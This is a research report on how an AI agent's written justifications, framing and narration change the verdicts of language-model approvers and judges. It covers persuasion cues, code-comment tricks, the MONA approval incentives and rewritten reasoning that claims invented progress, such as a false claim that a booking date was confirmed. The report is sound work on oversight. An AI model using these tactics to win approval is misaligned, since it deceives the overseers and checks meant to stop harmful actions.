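# How AI agents' justifications and framing sway the language models that approve their actions

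## What does a language model see when it approves an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or issue refunds. Each of these actions is a short piece of structured text, such as a command line or a function call with its arguments, that a program outside the model carries out. One wrong action can delete data or leak a password, so developers usually make the agent ask a person for permission before risky steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

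Some developers have therefore given the decision to a second language model, an approver, which allows or refuses a proposed action before it runs. Claude Code gained one on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar one. OpenAI says it keeps the two roles apart because developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The approver has no task to complete, but it must work out what the action is for, and some of what it reads may be text that the agent wrote, such as reasons, progress reports and assurances that all is well. The rest of this report examines how far that text can change the verdict when the action stays the same.

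### Approving, grading and rewarding

Most research on language models that give verdicts concerns judges, which grade finished work. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly. A model receives an input *x* (the thing to evaluate) and a context *C* (instructions, criteria, earlier conversation), and produces an evaluation, which may be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates or a choice from a list. An approver fits this definition, with a proposed action as *x* and a yes or no as the evaluation.

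A judge that grades a finished run can check the outcome, for instance whether the booking has the right date. An approver has to predict the outcome before the action runs, and if it predicts wrongly, the damage may be permanent. It is hard to say in advance which of the two an agent's text will sway more. An approver has no outcome to check the text against, but it has to decide only whether this step is permissible. Findings about judges are therefore evidence about approvers, but weaker evidence than findings about approvers themselves.

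A reward is a verdict in the form of a number, which a training algorithm uses to change the agent itself. A low reward makes that kind of behaviour rarer in future, while a refusal at run time stops one command and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### The four components of a submission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, used as the example throughout, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control program git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the user's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of their names and issued a command to delete the matching branches. Anthropic wants its approver to block this because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive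 and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

What the approver could read about this case falls into four components.

The user's instruction is the request to clean up old branches. The user controls it, except when one agent delegates to another. The first agent's order then takes the place of the user's message inside the second agent, so, as Anthropic points out, the task looks fully authorised whether or not any human asked for it.

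The executable action is the delete command. The agent chooses it, but the command that the approver reads is the command that will run. Nothing else the agent writes is constrained in this way. The agent can make the command look milder only by changing it or by hiding its effect in a script that the command starts. Code comments, commit messages and the short description attached to a tool call can travel with the action without this constraint, so the agent can make them as flattering as it likes. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for code review, where the change to the code is the substance and the accompanying title, description and commit messages are its presentation.

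The record of the environment holds what the tools returned, in this case the list of remote branches. Its contents come from programs and from whoever wrote the files and web pages the agent opened, which may include an attacker. The agent influences this record indirectly by choosing which queries to run. If the agent never checks who last worked on each branch, the approver will not find out either, unless it has its own source. Claude Code's approver, for example, sees the repository's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

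The remaining component is the text the agent writes. The agent alone controls this text, and nothing guarantees that it is true. It includes the rationale (the agent's explanation or justification for the action), progress reports, and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions).

Researchers who study whole runs use nearly the same division. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) represents a trajectory, the record of an agent's run, as a sequence of triples (*o*, *c*, *a*). Each triple contains an observation from the environment, a piece of chain of thought and an action. The user's task is not part of the sequence.

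Designers differ on what to show the approver. Claude Code's approver receives user messages and tool calls but none of the agent's prose, which makes it a reasoning-blind approver. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer typically also receives tool outputs and the updates that the agent shows to the user. An experimental approver in *The Agent Knew* (2026) receives the instructions, user turns, calls and tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning. Approval that relies wholly or partly on the agent's stated reasons can be called explanation-based approval.

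### Holding the action fixed

Suppose now that three agents submit the identical delete command, after the identical listing of remote branches, in answer to the identical request.

- One sends the bare command and nothing else.
- Another adds an honest account. It states that the branches are on the shared server, that the agent picked them by a pattern in their names, that the user did not mention remote branches, and that nobody has checked them for unfinished work.
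- A third adds a slanted account, in which the deletion is the routine tidying that the user asked for. The shared server and the method of selection do not come up.

The command deletes the same branches in all three cases, so if the approver refuses the bare command but allows it with the slanted account, the account alone changed the verdict. The fixed-action test makes this comparison by changing only the agent's text, with the action and the record held fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A persuasive rationale is one whose stated reasons change the verdict under this test. Selective framing changes it through the choice of what to mention, what to leave out and how to present the rest. The two overlap. The test does not require the text to be false, and each sentence in the slanted account could be defensible on its own. If the agent also claimed that the user had already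 approved the deletion, the submission would contain an unfaithful report, which is an account that the records contradict or do not support.

*Gaming the Judge* applies this design to agents that browse the web. A language model rewrites each piece of reasoning in a finished trajectory but leaves every observation and action unchanged, so any systematic change in the judge's verdict must come from the rewriting. The paper also reports a simpler experiment, which instructs one agent to write confidently and another to write plainly, then compares their grades. That experiment is weaker because an agent told to sound confident may also act differently.

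A changed verdict can be noise, however. Language models often answer the same input differently on different runs, so the test needs a baseline in which the experimenter resubmits the unchanged text. Such baselines are often thin. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of models that review code patches, twenty repeats could establish only that run-to-run reversals stay below about 16%, and only for the largest of the models. (The paper calls this quantity the "flip rate", a term that has another meaning below.)

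An approver could also pass the fixed-action test by ignoring everything it is shown, so that test should be paired with one in which the verdict ought to change. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test with fifty scenarios. Each places a single operation in four contexts, two in which the evidence authorises it and two in which it does not. For example, a grant of permission may be active in one context and withdrawn in another. An approver that always approves or always refuses gets half the contexts wrong. In the branch example, the verdict should change if the user names the remote branches and asks for their deletion. A good approver should then allow the command, however clumsily the agent explains it.

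### Approval as a training signal

The same text can matter during training. In reinforcement learning a model tries out actions, receives a reward for them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. An ordinary agent learns to choose its present action so as to maximise the expected value of

R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …

where R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because they do count, the agent can learn early steps whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get. In one experiment by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, an agent wrote tests first and then code to pass them, and it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. This is a multi-step reward hack: several steps that together earn a high reward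 for behaviour the designer would not want.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops all the later terms and puts an overseer's opinion in their place. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

R(s, a) + A(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation looks one step ahead, and any longer foresight has to come from the overseer, who must form the estimate without observing what the action leads to. Listing the remote branches earns little immediate reward, but an overseer may value it as a useful preparation. Deleting them should get a low A from an overseer who foresees that colleagues will lose work.

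An explanation can enter through A. Farquhar and colleagues allow for an agent that explains why its action is a good idea before the overseer assigns the approval. In their view this leaves the case for MONA intact but can make single-step reward hacking more likely, meaning a single undesired action that nevertheless earns a high reward. The reason is easy to see if one writes *t* for the explanation. The estimate becomes A(s, a, t), and training now searches over texts as well as actions. With the situation and the action fixed, an agent that replaces *t* by *t′* gains

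A(s, a, t′) − A(s, a, t)

without having done anything different to the branches. That difference is the fixed-action test in numerical form. The paper's own analysis of incentives points the same way. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations and rewards, but it keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its present step, for example by making a human rater expect a good outcome.

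Basing approval on actual outcomes, which no wording can alter, might close this opening, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it can also let multi-step hacking return. At the extreme, where the overseer plays out the whole task and counts the rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. So the kind of approval that guards against multi-step hacking depends on what the overseer believes about an action, and an explanation is an attempt to change those beliefs. Whether agents learn to exploit this in practice has to be tested. The paper offers MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and does not recommend it for today's.

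### Measuring the errors

An approver can make two kinds of error. A false approval occurs when it passes a bad action or, if it is acting as a judge, a failed task. A false refusal occurs when it turns down an acceptable action or a successful task. The table uses invented figures for one approver that reviews 100 good and 100 bad actions under three conditions.

| Condition | Good actions approved | False refusals | False approvals | Discrimination |
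|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare commands | 80% | 20% | 20% | 60 points |
| Agent adds a favourable account to every command | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Same accounts, approver under instructions to be stricter | 65% | 35% | 25% | 40 points |

The flip rate is the share of correct refusals that turn into approvals when only the agent's text changes. With bare commands, the approver correctly refused 80 of the 100 bad actions and wrongly approved 20. If 32 of the refusals become approvals when the favourable accounts are added, the flip rate is 32/80, or 40%. If 2 of the 20 earlier false approvals also become refusals, false approvals total 20 + 32 − 2 = 50, a rise of 30 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* reports both measures, but a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each paper reports.

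Strictness is how readily an approver refuses anything. Discrimination is how well it tells good actions from bad ones, measured here as the approval rate for good actions minus the approval rate for bad ones. In the last row of the table, the stricter instructions halve the false approvals but leave discrimination unchanged, because the approver also refuses more good actions. Discrimination is zero for an approver that approves everything or refuses everything, and it must shrink towards zero near either extreme, so it depends partly on strictness. It is still a much better guide than the number of bad actions stopped. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because an approver that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time when one action in a thousand is bad.

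Jing and colleagues' results show why it matters how many authorised requests a model approves, as well as how many forbidden ones. They gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 80 authorised and 80 forbidden requests and tried different formats for its answer. Two of the formats let no forbidden requests through, but one let through 10 of the authorised requests and the other 71, so discrimination (the gap between the two approval rates) was 12.5 points in the first and about 89 in the second. Much of the apparent caution in the poorer format came from unusable output, which blocked 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. The model refused only the other 22. A flip rate that counted unusable outputs as correct refusals would mean very little.

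Human approvers show the same trade-off. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people shown a conventional permission prompt approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones, a gap of 36.7 points. People shown a chronological log of the agent's actions approved 87.5% and 32.5%, a gap of 55 points. With a redesigned display of the same facts as the log, the gap was 61.7 points, but the evidence that this display reduced unsafe approvals compared with the log is weak, because the paper's interval for the reduction includes zero.

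An approver can discriminate between good and bad cases only if its input differs between them. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) studies models that act on claims from other agents, and records how often they act when the claim is true and when it is false. If a model sees the same input in both cases, the two rates will be equal in the long run. Suppose the agent claims that all the remote branches are already merged, and the record doesn't show whether they are. The submission is then the same whether the claim is true or false, so no approver, however capable, can achieve discrimination above zero on that question.

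Readers of this literature most often misread the term "false positive", because authors differ on what counts as the positive case. It means a false approval when the positive verdict is "success" and a false refusal when the positive verdict is "danger".

| Work | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaming the Judge* | Failed task passed as a success: false approval | Real success marked as a failure: false refusal |
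| Anthropic, on Claude Code's approver | Harmless action blocked: false refusal | Dangerous action let through: false approval |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, on code review | Repaired code flagged as vulnerable: false refusal | Vulnerable code not flagged: false approval |

The meaning of "recall" reverses in the same way. Anthropic uses it for the share of dangerous actions that the approver catches, so a fall in recall means more false approvals. *Gaming the Judge* uses it for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, so a fall means more false refusals.

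## How far do authority, majority and tone cues move language-model judges?

Researchers have spent several years measuring how irrelevant text affects a language model's verdicts, mostly with judges that grade answers or code. They usually run a version of the fixed-action test in which they add a cue, a feature that has no bearing on an answer's quality, such as an invented reference or a claim that most people agree with the answer. Koo and colleagues (2023) included majority opinion among the biases in their benchmark CoBBLEr, and Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fabricated citations could change a judge's verdicts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built on both papers in *Justice or Prejudice?* with CALM, a benchmark that inserts the cues automatically and covers twelve biases.

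### How CALM measures a cue

A typical CALM item is a question with two candidate answers. The judge picks the better one, and this choice is the verdict *y*. Ye and colleagues illustrate most of the biases they study with the question "Which is larger, 3.8 or 3.11?", where one answer correctly says 3.8 and the other says 3.11.

A second language model then inserts a single cue, under guidelines meant to preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. In the authority example, the wrong answer acquires an invented textbook reference. The judge chooses again, which gives the verdict *ŷ*. It also makes another choice between the original answers, with no cue, and this gives *y′*. Over N items the benchmark computes

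RR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they differ. RR is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that survive the cue. CR is the consistency rate, the share that survive a plain repetition. CR supplies the baseline for noise, so the difference CR − RR is a better guide to a cue's effect than RR alone.

The majority test, which measures what the literature calls bandwagon bias, adds a statement to the judge's instructions, such as that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The sentiment test gives an answer an emotional tone, such as regret about the result. Fallacy oversight is the tendency to overlook a bad argument for a correct conclusion, such as the argument that 3.8 is the larger of two numbers because it has fewer digits.

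The table gives robustness rates in per cent for the six judges. The figure in brackets is CR − RR, in percentage points.

| Judge | Authority | Majority | Sentiment | Fallacy oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2 (24.4) | 68.8 (21.8) | 80.4 (19.4) | 91.7 (8.1) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6 (1.0) | 63.8 (21.8) | 65.3 (33.7) | 96.9 (2.1) |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 (13.8) | 79.1 (13.4) | 69.9 (29.9) | 98.4 (1.4) |
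| GLM-4 | 79.6 (8.8) | 69.0 (19.4) | 67.9 (29.1) | 97.9 (−0.9) |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5 (5.0) | 61.0 (30.5) | 66.0 (33.9) | 98.5 (1.4) |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 (12.5) | 71.0 (19.4) | 65.1 (34.3) | 93.5 (5.9) |

GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added, but it kept only 85.6% when nothing changed, so the citation made hardly any measurable difference. For ChatGPT the difference was large. The authority and majority tests used only 150 items each, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Fake citations in the form of web addresses changed fewer verdicts than book references or quotations did.

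Majority opinion moved every judge, Claude 3.5 the most, although Ye and colleagues rate that model the most resilient overall. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

A robustness rate counts every changed verdict, whether the judge moved towards the text with the cue or away from it. In the sentiment results, the judge mostly moved away from emotional answers. Cheerfulness reduced an answer's chances least and fear reduced them most, so an agent would gain nothing from this effect by sounding pleased with its work. Some of the movement may not be bias, since a frightened explanation of a science problem is arguably a worse explanation.

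Fallacy oversight differs from the other tests because a faulty step is a real defect that a judge should react to. Judges may have earned their high scores without checking the reasoning. Ye and colleagues used factual questions for this test, and they suggest that one answer was often so clearly better that no bias could make up the difference. Cues generally had more effect in their other dataset, where the two answers were closer in quality. If the same holds for approvers, an agent's text will matter most for borderline actions.

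### Scores for newer judges

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applied CALM's format to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaged over twelve tests, and beyond the changes expected by chance, the cues changed 14.0% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for GPT-4o and 9.7% for the median 2026 judge, so the newer models showed no improvement over GPT-4o on this measure.

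The cues that work have changed, which the average does not show. With a margin of 0.05 for counting a judge as biased, none of the five recent judges showed majority bias, while one of the two older ones did. Three of the five showed authority bias, and all five showed sentiment bias. All five also showed a bias when the citation was attached to the better answer. A judge that already prefers that answer can change its verdict only by switching away from it, so this result may partly reflect distrust of the citation rather than deference to it.

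Some newer benchmarks avoid this ambiguity of direction. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated citations and scholarly jargon only to incorrect answers, so a verdict that moves towards the cue is a mistake. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that bias remained common even in strong judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's susceptibility scores ranged from 1.7 to 22.1 across twelve biases, where 0 means no susceptibility.

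It is less clear whether reasoning protects a judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their built-in thinking mode on and off, and found them more robust with it on for every bias tested, including majority opinion. Other experiments, described below, found that telling judges to reason step by step made them more susceptible. Both findings could be right if models trained to think at length check the answer properly, while models told to write out their reasons work the cue into them.

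### Persuasion inside the answer

CALM puts its majority claim in the judge's instructions, where an agent normally cannot write. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the persuasion in the answer, which is closer to what an agent could do. They had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level problems. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven types of persuasive sentence.

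- Consistency claims that the judge has approved similar work before.
- Reciprocity points to the author's effort and hopes for a fair return.
- Identity appeals to the judge's role as a lover of logic.
- Authority claims that an expert has checked the solution.
- Flattery praises the judge.
- Majority claims wide agreement.
- Pity mentions difficult circumstances.

Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for four of the judges (two sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), covering 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique. Their headline averages include only the combinations in which the score rose. The last column of the table gives the average across all 24.

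| Technique | Combinations in which the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Two of the seven techniques lowered scores on balance. GPT-4o scored wrong solutions 2.6% to 6.5% lower on all six benchmarks when they came with a majority claim. The strongest technique raised scores by about 3%, or roughly a tenth of a point on a typical score of 3.5. The largest single rise was 8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition problems. Combining the consistency and identity techniques had a larger effect, raising one judge's scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark.

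Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. Every solution in the main experiment was wrong, so the results cannot show whether the judges became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or only more lenient overall.

In a smaller experiment, Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of solutions. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41%, and the rest were ties. Adding a consistency claim to A raised its share to 42%, almost entirely from former ties, while B's share slipped to 40.5%. This fits the pattern in CALM, where cues had the most effect on close calls.

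Hwang and colleagues also tried two defences on this judge, using one of the six benchmarks. Warning the judge to ignore any persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of consistency and pity but did little against identity or reciprocity. Asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a score tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language appeared in the explanation. Since the test covered only one judge and one benchmark, it shows that a warning can fail, but not how often it would fail with a current model.

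Agents can use a version of the consistency technique by reminding an approver that it allowed the same kind of command earlier. That reminder could be legitimate evidence if the earlier approval happened and still applies, whereas in mathematics an appeal to earlier judgments is no evidence that an answer is correct.

### Comments in code

A pass-or-fail verdict on a program resembles approving an action more than a score or a comparison does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all comments from the code. Six judges decided whether each program was correct, with and without superficial changes. Some changes added a one-line comment in which the writer claimed expertise, admitted inexperience or declared the code correct.

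Claimed expertise had a small and uneven effect. GPT-4o passed 1 to 4 percentage points more wrong programs in the four languages with detailed results, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments hardly changed. Self-declared correctness had a much larger effect, which the table shows for four of the judges on Python programs.

| Judge | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Discrimination |
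|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 47.8 → 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 43.2 → 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 44.9 → 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 32.5 → 41.4 |

The comment mainly made the judges less strict. All four passed many more wrong programs, but they also passed more correct ones, and Claude and Llama got better at telling the two apart. Llama had been failing half of all correct programs, so it had a lot of room to become more lenient.

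This is reassuring only if good and bad programs carry the comment equally often. If only wrong programs carried it, Claude would pass 64.2% of correct programs and 34.7% of wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between these rates, would fall from 44.9 points to 29.5. An approver faces the same problem if agents write more reassuring text when their actions need more defending.

Comments that admitted inexperience made judges harsher in 95% of the cases tested. In JavaScript, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate for correct programs fell from 67.2% to 48.4%. Admitting inexperience lowered pass rates more than claiming expertise raised them, which puts an honest agent that mentions its own doubts at a disadvantage. The most damaging comments described a different task from the one the program performed, and they led judges to reject many correct programs.

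Moon and colleagues tried to counter the effects by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving its verdict. Comments declaring a Python program correct still raised the pass rate by 8.1 points for correct programs (8.4 without test cases) and by 6.7 points for wrong ones (11.7 without). Average accuracy on uncommented programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also found that authority and sentiment cues, among others, skewed verdicts on code, but the two judges it names are small Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

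### Panels of judges, and judges' explanations

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used CALM's method to test two ways of using several models instead of a single judge. In a debate, a judge gives a verdict, a critic responds, and the judge may revise its view over three rounds. In the other, a meta-judge reads the verdicts of several judges and either selects one or writes its own.

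In every pairing of judge and critic, a majority claim changed more verdicts after the first round of debate than before it. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o-mini, paired with a copy of itself, kept 74.6% of its verdicts despite the claim before the debate, 66.7% after one round and 70.4% after three. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, they did not correct for ordinary run-to-run changes, and they encouraged the critic to disagree. Stability fell in the same way in their tests of answer order and length, so debate may have made verdicts less stable in general. In two pairings, both with Llama 3.3 70B as critic, the judge was slightly more resistant to the majority claim after the third round than before the debate, on one of the datasets.

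Meta-judges kept their verdicts about as often as single judges did. With four verdicts to draw on, GPT-4o-mini kept 77.7% of its own verdicts under a majority claim, compared with 74.6% when it judged alone, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 78.3% to 73.1%. A panel corrects errors that its members make independently, but here every member had read the same claim, and a shared cue pushes them all the same way.

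Developers can sometimes detect a cue's influence in the judge's written explanation, but not always. Ye and colleagues found judges openly favouring answers because they contained citations, including fake ones. But when the judges' input indicated that an answer had been revised, they scored it higher without ever mentioning the revision. A judge can also identify a cue and still be swayed by it. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo inspect judging prompts for possible bias, it identified the majority claim every time, yet the same kind of claim had swayed its verdicts.

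Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied explanations in more detail, with five small open models comparing summaries of documents. In one test they made the tone of one summary more confident but left its facts alone. The probability that the judge would choose it rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, and in 48% to 67% of cases the explanation used language that matched the cue. When the judge had to work through fixed criteria before deciding, the shift was larger, at 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give a judge more opportunities to reward an assertive tone. (Agents that narrate their own work confidently raise the same issue, which the next section examines.)

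In another test, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same content with labels that described their origin, sometimes falsely. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation differed from the one given without labels by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that irrelevant information changes explanations, but it does not measure whether judges admit that the information influenced them. For example, an explanation can reflect a summary's confident tone by praising its precision, without acknowledging that the tone had any influence. The results also lack confidence intervals. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Tapwal and colleagues cite, addressed admission more directly and found that models often relied on hidden hints but left them out of their stated reasoning. An approver's logged explanations are therefore a poor way to check whether an agent's text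 swayed it.

### Two deployed reviewers that resisted

The strongest counter-evidence comes from code-review tools that real projects use. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 code changes, across 20 projects, that each reintroduced a known security vulnerability. They submitted isolated copies to each project's own review tool, either Claude Code or CodeRabbit. When the changes were described neutrally, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. They then adapted three cues from Moon and colleagues (claimed expertise, self-declared correctness and a misleading description of the change) and tried every combination on every change, for a total of 264 tests.

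Only one of the 29 rejections became an approval, and Claude Code rejected that change in all five repeats of the review. Some claims backfired. Claude Code had approved one change under the neutral description but rejected it when the description claimed to add a protection that the code in fact removed. In another review, it remarked that security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a comment. The sample is small. For any one template, no lasting success in 29 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Still, the results differ strikingly from those of Moon and colleagues, given how similar the cues were.

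The two setups differed in several ways. The reviewers ran newer models than Moon and colleagues' judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They could also search the project's files and history, and one review cited the project's security policy. They were instructed to look for vulnerabilities, so they had more reason to distrust an unsupported assurance than a judge that only has to decide whether a program solves a puzzle. The changes may also have been easier to recognize as bad, since the reviewers rejected nearly all of them from the start, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini had passed more than a third of the wrong Python programs.

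No experiment separates these explanations, but there is some evidence on each. Newer models alone are unlikely to account for the difference. The 2026 judges still reacted to citations and tone in CALM's format, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found fewer vulnerabilities when a prompt described the code as free of bugs. Access to the repository clearly helped in some reviews, but in others the reviewer only had to notice that the description contradicted the code it was shown. Moon and colleagues' judges, which had no repository, also became harsher when a comment described the wrong task.

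The crudeness of the cues mattered. Descriptions tailored to the particular change, with repeated attempts allowed, eventually got nearly all of the vulnerable changes past the same two tools. The models, their access and their instructions were the same as before, so these were not enough protection on their own. The reviewers resisted generic self-praise, which suggests that an agent gains little by merely telling a capable reviewer that its work is safe. This does not show that such a reviewer ignores an argument about the specific change.

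### From grading answers to allowing actions

Researchers who test judges choose a cue in advance and add it to hundreds of items regardless of their content. An agent writes its rationale for one action, after reading the record, and may need approval to finish its task. It can also cite real files and results. Its rationale could therefore sway a judge more than the cues in judge benchmarks do. The benchmark figures don't estimate the typical effect either, because agents may rarely invent expert endorsements or plead for pity.

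Judges and approvers also give different kinds of verdict. In a pairwise comparison, the judge usually has to pick one answer, so a slight preference is enough to change the result. An approver considers a single action and can always refuse it. If it allows actions that score above some threshold, a rise of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale changes the decision only for actions that were within a tenth of a point of that threshold. How many actions fall in that range depends on the deployment, and no judge benchmark measures it. Moon and colleagues' pass rates transfer better to approvers, but a wrong answer to a programming puzzle does no damage, and their judges had no instruction to refuse when in doubt.

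These benchmarks also make the approver's task look simpler than it is, because a judge can get a perfect robustness score by ignoring every cue. In the remote-branches example, a statement that the repository's owner has agreed to the deletion is an appeal to authority. The approver has to check whether it is true, because a true statement of this kind may be the best reason to allow the command.

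## Does the agent's narration change the verdict when its actions stay the same?

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent's running account of its own work changes a verdict. The researchers took finished runs of web agents and changed only the reasoning between the actions.

### How the experiment worked

The study used 800 trajectories covering 659 tasks in ten categories, such as shopping, booking accommodation and filling in forms. Of these, 300 came from AgentRewardBench, an existing collection that includes success labels. The researchers collected the other 500 with agents built on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 405B.

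The judge received the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the screenshots, then answered "success" or "failure". Nine models that can read images served as judges, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4, in thinking mode, rewrote the agent's narration. It had to write exactly one passage per action, leave the action unchanged, and use only information available by that step. It produced one version of each run for each strategy and got no feedback from the judges.

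In one run, an agent had to find a package deal at a hot spring resort in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April, but it clicked on 31 March as the check-in date. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select 30 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the wrong click and marked the run as failed. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini then marked the run as successful, although the list of actions still included the click on 31 March. The rewriting also made the rest of the run sound successful, so the false claim about the date may not fully explain the changed verdict.

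### Changes of style and changes of content

Two of the five rewriting strategies changed only the style of the reasoning, making the agent sound either confident or careful and methodical, and the rules for both forbade new claims. The other three changed the content by having the agent report progress it had not made, blame website problems that had not occurred, or reinterpret the task so that its actions seemed to fit.

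What the agent claimed had more effect than its tone. A confident tone raised false approvals by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and a careful tone had less effect. Invented progress had the largest effect on average, raising false approvals by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V and by about 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Blaming the website raised Claude's rate by 7.8 points. Warnings, rubrics and extra computation reduced these effects but did not remove them.

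The table covers five of the nine judges. The F1 and discrimination figures are for the original text.

| Judge | F1 score | Discrimination | False approvals, original text | False approvals, invented progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 74 points | 6.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 69 points | 15.6% | about 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 62 points | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.86 | 63 points | 30.6% | over 50% |
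| Pixtral 12B | 0.81 | 49 points | 41.9% | about 78% |

The published rates suggest that there were about 360 failed runs. If so, o4-mini wrongly passed 23 of them with the original text and 50 with invented progress, while GPT-4o wrongly passed 105 and 203, respectively.

The abstract gives the increase as up to 90%, which appears to be a relative rise rather than a rise in percentage points. GPT-4o's false approvals rose by 27.3 points from 29.2%, or about 94%, but it still rejected more than 40% of the failed runs. Relative figures can also make a robust judge look fragile. The rise for o4-mini was 117%, larger than GPT-4o's, only because o4-mini started with so few false approvals.

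GPT-4o's flip rate was 41.8%, which means that around 107 of its roughly 255 correct refusals became approvals.

*Gaming the Judge* concludes that a judge's ordinary accuracy does not predict its robustness. Accuracy here means F1, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of real successes that the judge approves. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same F1, but invented progress raised GLM's false approvals about three times as much as Claude's. F1 does not show this difference because a lenient judge offsets its false approvals by approving more of the real successes. In the table, the judges that approved few failures before the rewriting also resisted it best. Five judges are too few to establish a rule, but a developer choosing an approver would probably learn more from the false approval rate and discrimination than from F1.

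Style and content are not fully separate. A confident rewrite that adds no claims can still drop a doubt the agent had expressed, and that doubt is evidence about the agent's work. Also, none of the five strategies was a neutral paraphrase, so part of the effect could come from a more fluent model writing the text. That part is probably small, because the fluent model also wrote the careful style, which had little effect.

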